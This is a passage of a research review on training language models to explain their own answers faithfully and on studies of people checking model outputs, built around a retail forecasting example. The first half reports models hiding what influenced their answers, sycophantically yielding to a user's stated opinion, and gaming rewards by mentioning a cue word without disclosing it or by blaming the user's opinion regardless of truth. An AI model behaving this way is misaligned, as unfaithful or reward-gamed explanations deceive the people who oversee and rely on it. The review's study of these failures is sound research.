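A model may be able to detect that something changed its answer and still leave it out of the explanation. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B separately to detect such influences and to mention them. They inserted a stray word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed.

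The researchers first fine-tuned the models to answer yes or no when asked whether the inserted text had changed their answer. According to the paper, the correlation between these replies and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66, but its text and tables disagree on some individual results, particularly for Llama. In the tables, Qwen's correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for stray words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions, but reached only 0.12 and 0.13 on two unfamiliar sets of questions. The fine-tuned models still did not mention these influences when they explained their answers.

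The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train disclosure. The reward was

$$r = \mathbf{1}[M = I]$$

where $I$ is 1 if the insertion changed the answer and $M$ is 1 if the explanation mentions it. A model that always mentioned the insertion would earn the reward only half the time, because the training data contained equal numbers of insertions that did and didn't matter. The table shows the correlation between influence and mention:

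| Insertion | Model | Before | After | Unfamiliar questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray word | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Stray word | Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Opinion | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

If influence and mention each occur in half the cases, a correlation of 0.66 means they match in 83% of cases. Only Qwen's training on opinions transferred strongly to new questions. Training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other. The paper highlights a score of 0.178 for Llama, but its text and table are inconsistent about which kind Llama had trained on.

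### Rewarding reasoning that helps predict the model

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model's written reasoning if it helps a second model, the simulator, predict what the first will do when the input changes. Their main experiments use cues, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of two answers:

1. The model answers a question with the cue and again without it.
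2. The simulator reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer, and predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to say openly what the cue did. It has up to ten attempts to write a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely. Then the cycle starts again, for up to six rounds.

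In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and says they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered "no" and treated the donut as a minor matter. After training, it wrote that such behaviour is typically judged unacceptable, added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and again answered "no". The model still gave in to the user, but a reader could now see that it had. The training rewards disclosure, so a model may keep following cues such as the user's opinion.

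To score how well the simulator detects the influence of cues, Hase and Potts use

$$G = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}$$

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies. If it identifies 90% of them and wrongly attributes 10% of the others to the cue, $G$ is 90%. If it attributes every answer to the cue, $G$ is zero. On general-knowledge questions, training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 35 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. For Qwen3-235B, describing the test in the prompt added 11 points and training added 36.

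The method improved the simulator's accuracy much less when the changes to the input were more varied. Hase and Potts had a model write related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least", and accuracy rose by about 2 points. In two of the four main question sets, it rose because the answers themselves had become easier to predict, and the reasoning did not help. On general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell slightly.

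Cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, were also difficult. Qwen3-235B's score on these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. A forecasting model trained this way might disclose an email requesting 1,250 units but not one that led it to decide against an increase.

Hase and Potts also found no transfer between cues and the more varied questions. A further experiment suggests that the varied questions are hard because the model has to predict which cue to discuss. When the cue appeared only in the second version of a question, the model's reasoning often covered the wrong cue. A forecasting model likewise can't predict whether the planner will later ask about the promotion, the weather or a competitor's prices.

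### Learning to pass the test

A model may learn whatever satisfies the scoring, as one of the explanations that Cheah and colleagues rewarded shows. In the question, a hurried character called Remy gets straight to the point while giving directions, and Llama has to choose what Remy will want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one of the options made Llama switch away from that option. The trained model's explanation mentioned in passing that Remy wouldn't worry about organizing the directions in a "tutorially fashion". It earned the full reward because it contained the word, even though it didn't tell the reader that the word had changed the answer.

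Karvonen and colleagues found a cruder failure when they trained models on written explanations of their behaviour. They asked Qwen3-8B to explain its verdicts on personal disputes in which the user had stated an opinion. Before training, its explanations named the user's opinion as a cause about 1% of the time. After training, they did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 82% of those where it hadn't, so the model had learned to give this explanation whether or not it was true. A much larger Qwen model distinguished the two cases better, with 61% and 31%.

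The trained explanations also made strong models worse at predicting the trained model's unusual behaviour in real conversations, though they helped weak models. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the worse predictions to confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Training the model on a narrower question, whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, worked much better and carried over to planted hints that the model hadn't trained on.

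The results from Hase and Potts are harder to dismiss as a trick. They kept six of their twelve cues out of training, and gpt-oss-120b still scored about 81% on those. Training a smaller model on general-knowledge questions also raised its scores on medical, science and ethical questions by 28 to 47 points. A model that had learned to blame every cue would have scored zero. The trained models could still have learned a general habit of reporting suggestions from other people, which would lead a model to report the sales director's email but not a misread calendar.

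Anyone who trains a model on one test should check the result with another, though existing measures of faithfulness have often failed on known cases. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) warn against relying on hint-based tests alone and point out that an explanation that omits the hint isn't necessarily unfaithful.

### Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation

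Training can also make an explanation true by changing the model's behaviour to match it. If the model writes "promotion" but bases its forecast on the email, training could teach it to write "email" or to base the forecast on the promotion. The retailer might welcome the second outcome, but wouldn't want a model that follows emails more often because it has learned to mention them.

Hase and Potts faced this risk. They give extra weight to reasoning that corrects a simulator's prediction, which mostly happens when a cue has changed the answer. This trains the model more strongly both to report the cue's influence and to follow the cue. At five times the normal weight, sufficiently large models followed cues about as often as before, but a higher weight could make them do so more. Cheah and colleagues measured influence only once, before training, and acknowledge that some of their gains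 may come from the models' answers drifting towards those measurements.

Guo and colleagues studied this drift directly. They added a penalty for changes in behaviour to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(e \mid q)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The first term trains the model to give explanation $e$ when asked question $q$ about its behaviour. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's answers $y$ to ordinary inputs $x$ move away from those of the original model, $p_0$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

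Some drift remained, so in some cases the old and new behaviour called for different explanations. Although the training data contained only the old explanations, the model trained with the penalty gave the one that fitted its new behaviour in 79% of these cases for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. When the researchers altered the model's activations on the questions with hints, changes that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation (a correlation of 0.89, against 0.53 without the penalty). The researchers trained each model on just one kind of cue, so it is unclear whether these results would hold for a model with dozens of possible influences.

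Karvonen and colleagues also tried such a penalty with Qwen3-8B. The model's ordinary behaviour stayed almost unchanged, and its predictions about itself were no better than without the penalty.

Training a separate copy of a model to explain the original leaves the original unchanged. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict what the original would answer if a hint were removed. The copy's share of fully correct predictions rose from 8.9% to 83.4%. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, reached 58.1%.

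The gap suggests that a model has some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks, an idea called the privileged access hypothesis. The evidence for it is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same two models and more varied behaviour, and the outsider did just as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, also cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their output is) no better than that of other models. If outsiders do as well in forecasting, a retailer could train one model to explain another's forecasts.

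### A sketch for the washing powder forecast

None of these studies trained a model to explain forecasts, schedules or allocations, so what follows is an untested sketch. The retailer would start with perhaps 5,000 past records that contain both a promotion and an email, and run each one in four versions:

| Version | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Full input | 1,250 |
| Promotion deleted | 1,230 |
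| Email deleted | 1,020 |
| Both deleted | 1,000 |

In this invented case, the email accounts for 230 of the 250 extra units and the promotion for 20. The training target would be:

```json
{
  "reason": "email from sales director",
  "evidence": "email-5581",
  "effect_units": {"email": 230, "promotion": 20}
}
```

With ten runs per version, 5,000 records need 200,000 runs. A copy of the forecasting model would then learn to produce these fields from the input and the finished forecast, while the original kept making the forecasts. The format would also need a way to record cases where either the promotion or the email is enough on its own.

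To test the copy, engineers would delete facts from records it hadn't seen and compare the measured effects with the ones it reported. Some of these records should contain influences that never appeared in training, such as a note from a supplier. The results so far suggest that the copy would be most likely to fail on those records.

Reporting amounts is also harder than giving the yes-or-no or single-word answers used in most of these studies. The closest precedent may be 2025 work by Plunkett and colleagues. According to Hase and Potts, Plunkett's team trained models to report the preferences behind their choices, for instance between hypothetical condos.

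If the copy worked, many records might list the sales director's email as the reason. The retailer could then remove such emails from the forecasting model's input, but it would have to measure the effects again, because the old targets would come from a model that could still read the emails.

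## Studies of people checking model outputs

A planner can like an explanation, trust the forecast because of it, understand every word, and still approve 1,520 units when the correct total is 1,250. Liking, trust, understanding and correct decisions are separate outcomes, but studies with people often measure one and draw conclusions about another.

| Outcome | Usual measure | In the promotion example |
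|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ratings, or a choice between formats | The planner prefers records that come with a reason |
| Trust | Ratings, or how often people accept an output | The planner approves 1,250 without opening the calendar |
| Understanding | Questions about the content | The planner can explain that 25% of the baseline is 250 units |
| Catching errors | Responses to known errors | The planner stops 1,520 and lets 1,250 through |

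The last outcome needs two measurements, because a planner who rejected every record would catch every error.

The ratings of LEXMA's messages mostly measured liking and trust. In the test with family activities, the group that rated its explanations higher didn't make better plans. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) presents a self-explaining prediction method but makes no claim about trust or the quality of people's decisions, partly because unfaithful explanations can also raise trust.

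### Six layouts for the same solution

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) measured all four outcomes with the same 50 people. GPT-5 solved short problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering, and wrote up each solution in six formats. The researchers started with 140 problems and kept 27 that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format. For nine of these, they made copies of the solutions with one error each, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem.

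Each participant saw three problems, each in all six formats and in random order. One problem tested understanding, one tested error detection (with errors in some of the formats), and one was used to ask about trust. At the end, participants chose the format they had found most helpful, though five saw no difference between the formats.

| Format | What the reader sees | Preferred by | False alarms | Correct location |
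|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | An answer without worked reasoning | 3 | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 60.0% (15 of 25) |
| Step by step | Plain reasoning in order | 11 | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 95.5% (21 of 22) |
| Majority vote | Reasoning for the most common answer in five attempts | 0 | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 73.2% (30 of 41) |
| Plan-and-solve | A plan, then its execution | 13 | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 57.1% (12 of 21) |
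| Least-to-most | Smaller questions, answered in turn | 11 | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 90.5% (19 of 21) |
| Buffer of thoughts | A general template, then its application | 7 | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 52.2% (12 of 23) |

A false alarm means that a participant pointed to an error in a correct solution or couldn't tell whether it had one. The last column shows how often participants pointed to the right step, counting only faulty solutions in which they pointed to a step.

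Plan-and-solve was the most popular format, with 26% of the votes. Plain step-by-step text had 22%, a difference of only two people, although the two formats differed greatly in how well people located errors. In every format, people noticed that something was wrong between 92% and 96% of the time (counting those who answered "I cannot determine"), but how often they could say where the error was varied by format. None of the 12 people who found the faulty step in a plan-and-solve text also named the right type of error, compared with 10 of the 21 who found it in step-by-step text.

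The counts are small. For false alarms, plan-and-solve and step-by-step text differ by three answers, and by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 42% of the time. For location, the figure is about 0.4%. That is much stronger evidence of a difference, but it is weakened by the fact that six formats allow fifteen such comparisons.

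Lim and colleagues stress that participants chose least-to-most as the best format for critical evaluation, although it led to the most false alarms. But participants' opinion of the format was partly right, because they also voted it the easiest for locating errors, and it came second on that measure.

The trust ratings followed a different pattern again. On a scale from 1 (would definitely verify) to 5 (would not verify), people were most inclined to check the direct answer (1.84) and least inclined to check plan-and-solve (2.64), the format in which they often picked the wrong step. Step-by-step text was rated highest for reliance (4.04 out of 5) and ease of understanding (4.12).

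To test understanding, the researchers asked participants which step mattered most. They had no answer key, so they measured agreement among participants on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. The formats scored between 0.11 and 0.37. The template format had the lowest score, but it was also the one in which most people (64%) saw a shift in the reasoning. Headings and templates may help readers see that a text has parts without helping them identify the most important one.

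The researchers recruited participants through announcements in the principal investigator's courses. The problems came from standard benchmarks and took fewer than four steps on average, and one model wrote all the solutions. Participants also saw correct and faulty versions of the same problem side by side in different formats, so a correct version could reveal the error in a faulty one. This may be one reason they noticed so many errors. A planner with four hundred records a week sees only one version of each, and most of the records are correct.

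### Which sentence made the difference?

A planner may want to know which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell. They used reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 school maths problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model generate a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it.

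Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions, with a bonus for high scores. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin without the influential sentence.

Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. A technical background, experience with AI and more time on a question made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time, so having several planners vote wouldn't help much.

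The score was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9%, below chance, for Qwen3's. People apparently had a consistent but often wrong idea of what had influenced Qwen3.

One example shows why the task is hard. In the question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader would naturally choose the one that mentions the 60 metres. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model went on to consider what it should find first. Removing the sentence with the 60 metres changed nothing, probably because the model could still read the figure in the question.

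This is the problem of two sufficient causes again, and it limits what the result means. The participants may have understood the logic of the solution, but they couldn't tell which words had influenced the model's next sentence. Identifying those words takes a different skill from finding a wrong sum. The test also doesn't cover influence on the final answer. Still, a planner who reads the reasoning and concludes that the third sentence produced the 25% is making the same kind of judgment. Levy and colleagues recommend treating such text as something to investigate.

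### Trust in a planner that is sometimes wrong

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the first study in this section to use plans. It compared a solver with a language model, GPT-4o, on a standard puzzle in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. Thirty people recruited online judged two plans from each of four planners: the solver, GPT-4o alone, GPT-4o with explanations, and GPT-4o with the option to request a revision from a chosen step onwards. The solver's plans were always right, while half of the plans from each version of GPT-4o were wrong.

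| Planner | Correct judgments out of 2 | Trust after feedback or revision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 1.76 | 6.27 |
| Language model | 1.52 | 3.85 |
| Language model with explanations | 1.76 | No significant difference from the model alone |
| Language model with revision | 1.38 | 4.45 |

Correctness had by far the clearest effect on trust. Participants trusted the solver more than the language model, and the difference was statistically significant both before and after they learned whether a plan was right. They also judged the solver's plans correctly more often, but that difference was not significant. The comparison also favors the solver, because someone who accepted every plan would score 2 out of 2 with the solver and 1 out of 2 with the language model.

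Explanations significantly improved people's judgments, but the researchers wrote them by hand and included the verdict, for example that a plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 to room 1. Participants in this condition read the verdict before accepting or rejecting the plan, whereas with the solver and the plain language model they decided before seeing it. Surprisingly, about one in eight decisions made with these explanations still went against the verdict. The result is weak evidence about explanations that a model writes itself, and better evidence for showing planners the outcome of a reliable check, such as "total doesn't match baseline plus 25%".

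With revision, trust was somewhat higher and judgments were somewhat worse, but neither difference was significant. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed a revised plan was a corrected one, although the same model wrote both versions. The study had 30 participants and two plans per condition, so a larger study would need to test this explanation.

### Forecasters at work

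In *Designing Transparency for Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, Vössing, Kühl and colleagues (2022) worked with a company whose software predicts restaurants' revenue. Managers adjust these forecasts before they schedule staff. Unlike students and online workers, the people in this study bear the consequences of a bad forecast. The forecasts came from conventional machine learning, not a language model.

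The study took place in two restaurants of the same chain, less than a kilometre apart, each with one experienced manager. After three weeks with the ordinary software, the first manager got a panel listing the forecast's inputs, which were the weather, past revenue and holidays. The second got a list of local events that the forecast did not take into account. The researchers then recorded three more weeks. They scaled the errors so that 1 is the average error from using the previous week's revenue as the forecast.

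| | Inputs shown: before → after | Missing events shown: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the manager adjusted | 35% → 63% | 53% → 51% |
| Adjustments in the wrong direction | 50% → 44% | 46% → 41% |
| Error of the software's forecast | 0.524 → 0.569 | 0.375 → 0.425 |
| Error after the manager's adjustments | 0.546 → 0.544 | 0.378 → 0.417 |

Both managers made the forecasts worse before the change, by 4.2% and 0.7%, and improved them afterwards, by 4.4% and 1.7%. Vössing and colleagues conclude that transparency helped the managers use their own knowledge.

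The last two rows are a reason for some caution. The first manager's final forecasts were no more accurate than before, and the second's were less accurate. The software did worse in the second period, so the managers had more to correct. They may have corrected it because of the new panels, or because its mistakes in those weeks were easier to see. Each panel had only one manager, so nobody can separate the two explanations.

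Trust also did not track accuracy. The first manager's average rating of the software's competence rose from 3.8 to 5.6 out of 7, but he adjusted far more of its forecasts. The second manager's rating of its reliability fell from 3.8 to 3.0 after he saw what the forecast left out, yet his adjustments improved. If the company had judged the panels by trust alone, it would have dropped the second panel.

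A larger experiment had similar results, though its participants were not working planners. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, set out to recruit 240 online workers who had jobs in management or sales or planned to enter those fields. They reviewed forecasts of Walmart food sales in one of three displays. The plain display showed only the forecast. The transparent display also broke the forecast into parts, for example a general level of 72 units, minus 28.4 for the time of year, minus 16.5 because it was a Monday, plus 43.1 for Memorial Day, for a total of about 70. The third display let people change the parts themselves.

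The transparent display reduced harmful adjustments. Letting people edit the parts led to the most damaging adjustments overall. Users were most satisfied with the plain display, which explained nothing, so a retailer choosing software by user satisfaction would have picked it over the transparent display.

*Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (Feddersen and Cleophas, 2024) describes behavioural research on forecasts broken down in this way as scarce and cites the restaurant study as related work. Larger studies of planners cover other questions. *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, from KLU, a logistics university in Hamburg, summarizes research on 30 million forecasts at a European retailer. It aims to help planners decide when to step in. Planners at Microsoft use language models in their work, and the company offers them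 courses and a list of questions the tool can answer. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report the time these planners saved, but not the errors they caught.

There seems to be very little evidence from planners at work. Only one of these studies tested in the field whether an explanatory display improved decisions, and it had two participants and didn't use a language model. None of the studies involved transport, city or emergency planners.

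### Do explanations help only when they make checking cheaper?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it helps the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld use this to account for why explanations so often disappoint. Their standard is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

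Their example is a maze. If an AI says only that a route to the exit exists, a person who doubts it has to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow it with a finger and see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, highlighting the words that most influenced a model's verdict on a film review tells the reader something about the model, but the reader still has to read the review to know whether the verdict is right.

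Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, people given explanations didn't outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three, they outperformed both, but they also did so without explanations. In the other five, explanations helped, and in all five the explanation made the answer easier to check. But Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, and they already knew the results.

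The theory also applies to forecasts. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI recommends the nearest. A drawn route to that exit is no longer enough to check the recommendation, because the person can't see how long the other routes are. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see all three routes. Similarly, a planner who has to choose between 15% and 25% needs more than the calendar entry for this promotion.

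Even then, nobody can fully verify a forecast in advance. Fok and Weld point out that some outcomes depend on things neither the person nor the AI can observe, so they object to judging reliance on AI by results alone. If the shop sells 1,100 units, the planner who approved 1,250 may still have made the best decision available at the time.

They also argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision, but accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do.

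*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test of the theory because its experiment varied explanations and sources separately. The 308 participants answered hard yes-or-no and either-or questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, and half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting detail, three clickable links, both or neither.

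| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People accepted wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as Fok and Weld would predict. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may reflect other differences between the two groups.

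Some explanations did help. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This also fits the theory, since a reader can see that 213 million is less than two thirds of 430 million without looking anything up. A model that writes more consistent explanations could therefore make its errors harder to catch.

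Explanations can raise people's overall accuracy while making them worse at catching errors, so whether they look useful depends on which of these a company measures. Suppose an AI is right 95 times out of 100, and people accept its answers at the rates in the table. They would make the right decision about 71 times with sources alone and about 77 times with explanations added, because they would reject fewer right answers. But they would also accept slightly more of the five wrong answers (3.8 instead of 3.4 on average). If they accepted everything without reading it, they would be right 95 times. People would probably behave differently with such a reliable AI, so the exact figures don't carry over.

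### A display for the washing powder forecast

For the planner, the cheapest check is one that needs no click and no arithmetic. A screen built on these findings might look like this:

```text
WASHING POWDER, WEEK 32                    Forecast: 1,250

Baseline           1,000   matches the forecasting program
Adjustment         +25%    adds 250 units; total is correct
Calendar entry     "Washing powder, 30% off, week 32"
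Past promotions    +14%, +19%, +26%
Also in the input  Sales director's email: "hoping for 1,250"
Model's reason     "promotion" (not tested)
```

Ordinary code fills in every line except the adjustment and the model's reason. If the total were 1,520, the second line would show that, and the planner wouldn't have to find the mistake. The calendar entry appears in full because many people never open a link. If the promotion belonged to week 23, the wrong number would appear right below the heading. The past promotions serve the same purpose as the other routes through the maze, showing that 25% is possible but near the top of the range.

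Like the second restaurant manager's panel, the email line includes something that should make the planner reconsider. It also names the test to ask for. After an engineer runs that test, the last line could read "forecast stays at 1,250 without the promotion". Until then, it reads "not tested" so that the planner doesn't mistake the reason for a finding.

The model's written reasoning is deliberately left out. An engineer may want it, but the planner would have to guess which sentences mattered, and people are bad at that. If the retailer wants to show some reasoning, plain steps in order are safer than a plan with headings.

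When the planner changes the figure, the software should prompt for a reason. Feddersen's review cites an experiment from 2000 in which asking people for reasons, or making them request an adjustment explicitly, reduced harmful changes and kept the useful ones. It also cites evidence that very restrictive software can lead to larger, more harmful adjustments, so a short text field for the reason is better than a locked forecast.

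Nobody has tested this display. The retailer could do so by planting errors, which would reveal more than asking planners whether they like it. Over a few months, it could mix 80 faulty records in with the real ones, with wrong totals, promotions from other weeks and increases copied from emails. Half would appear in the old display and half in the new one. If planners caught 20 of 40 in the old display and 30 of 40 in the new one, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The retailer would also have to count how many sound forecasts planners rejected in each display, and remove the planted records before anyone ordered stock.
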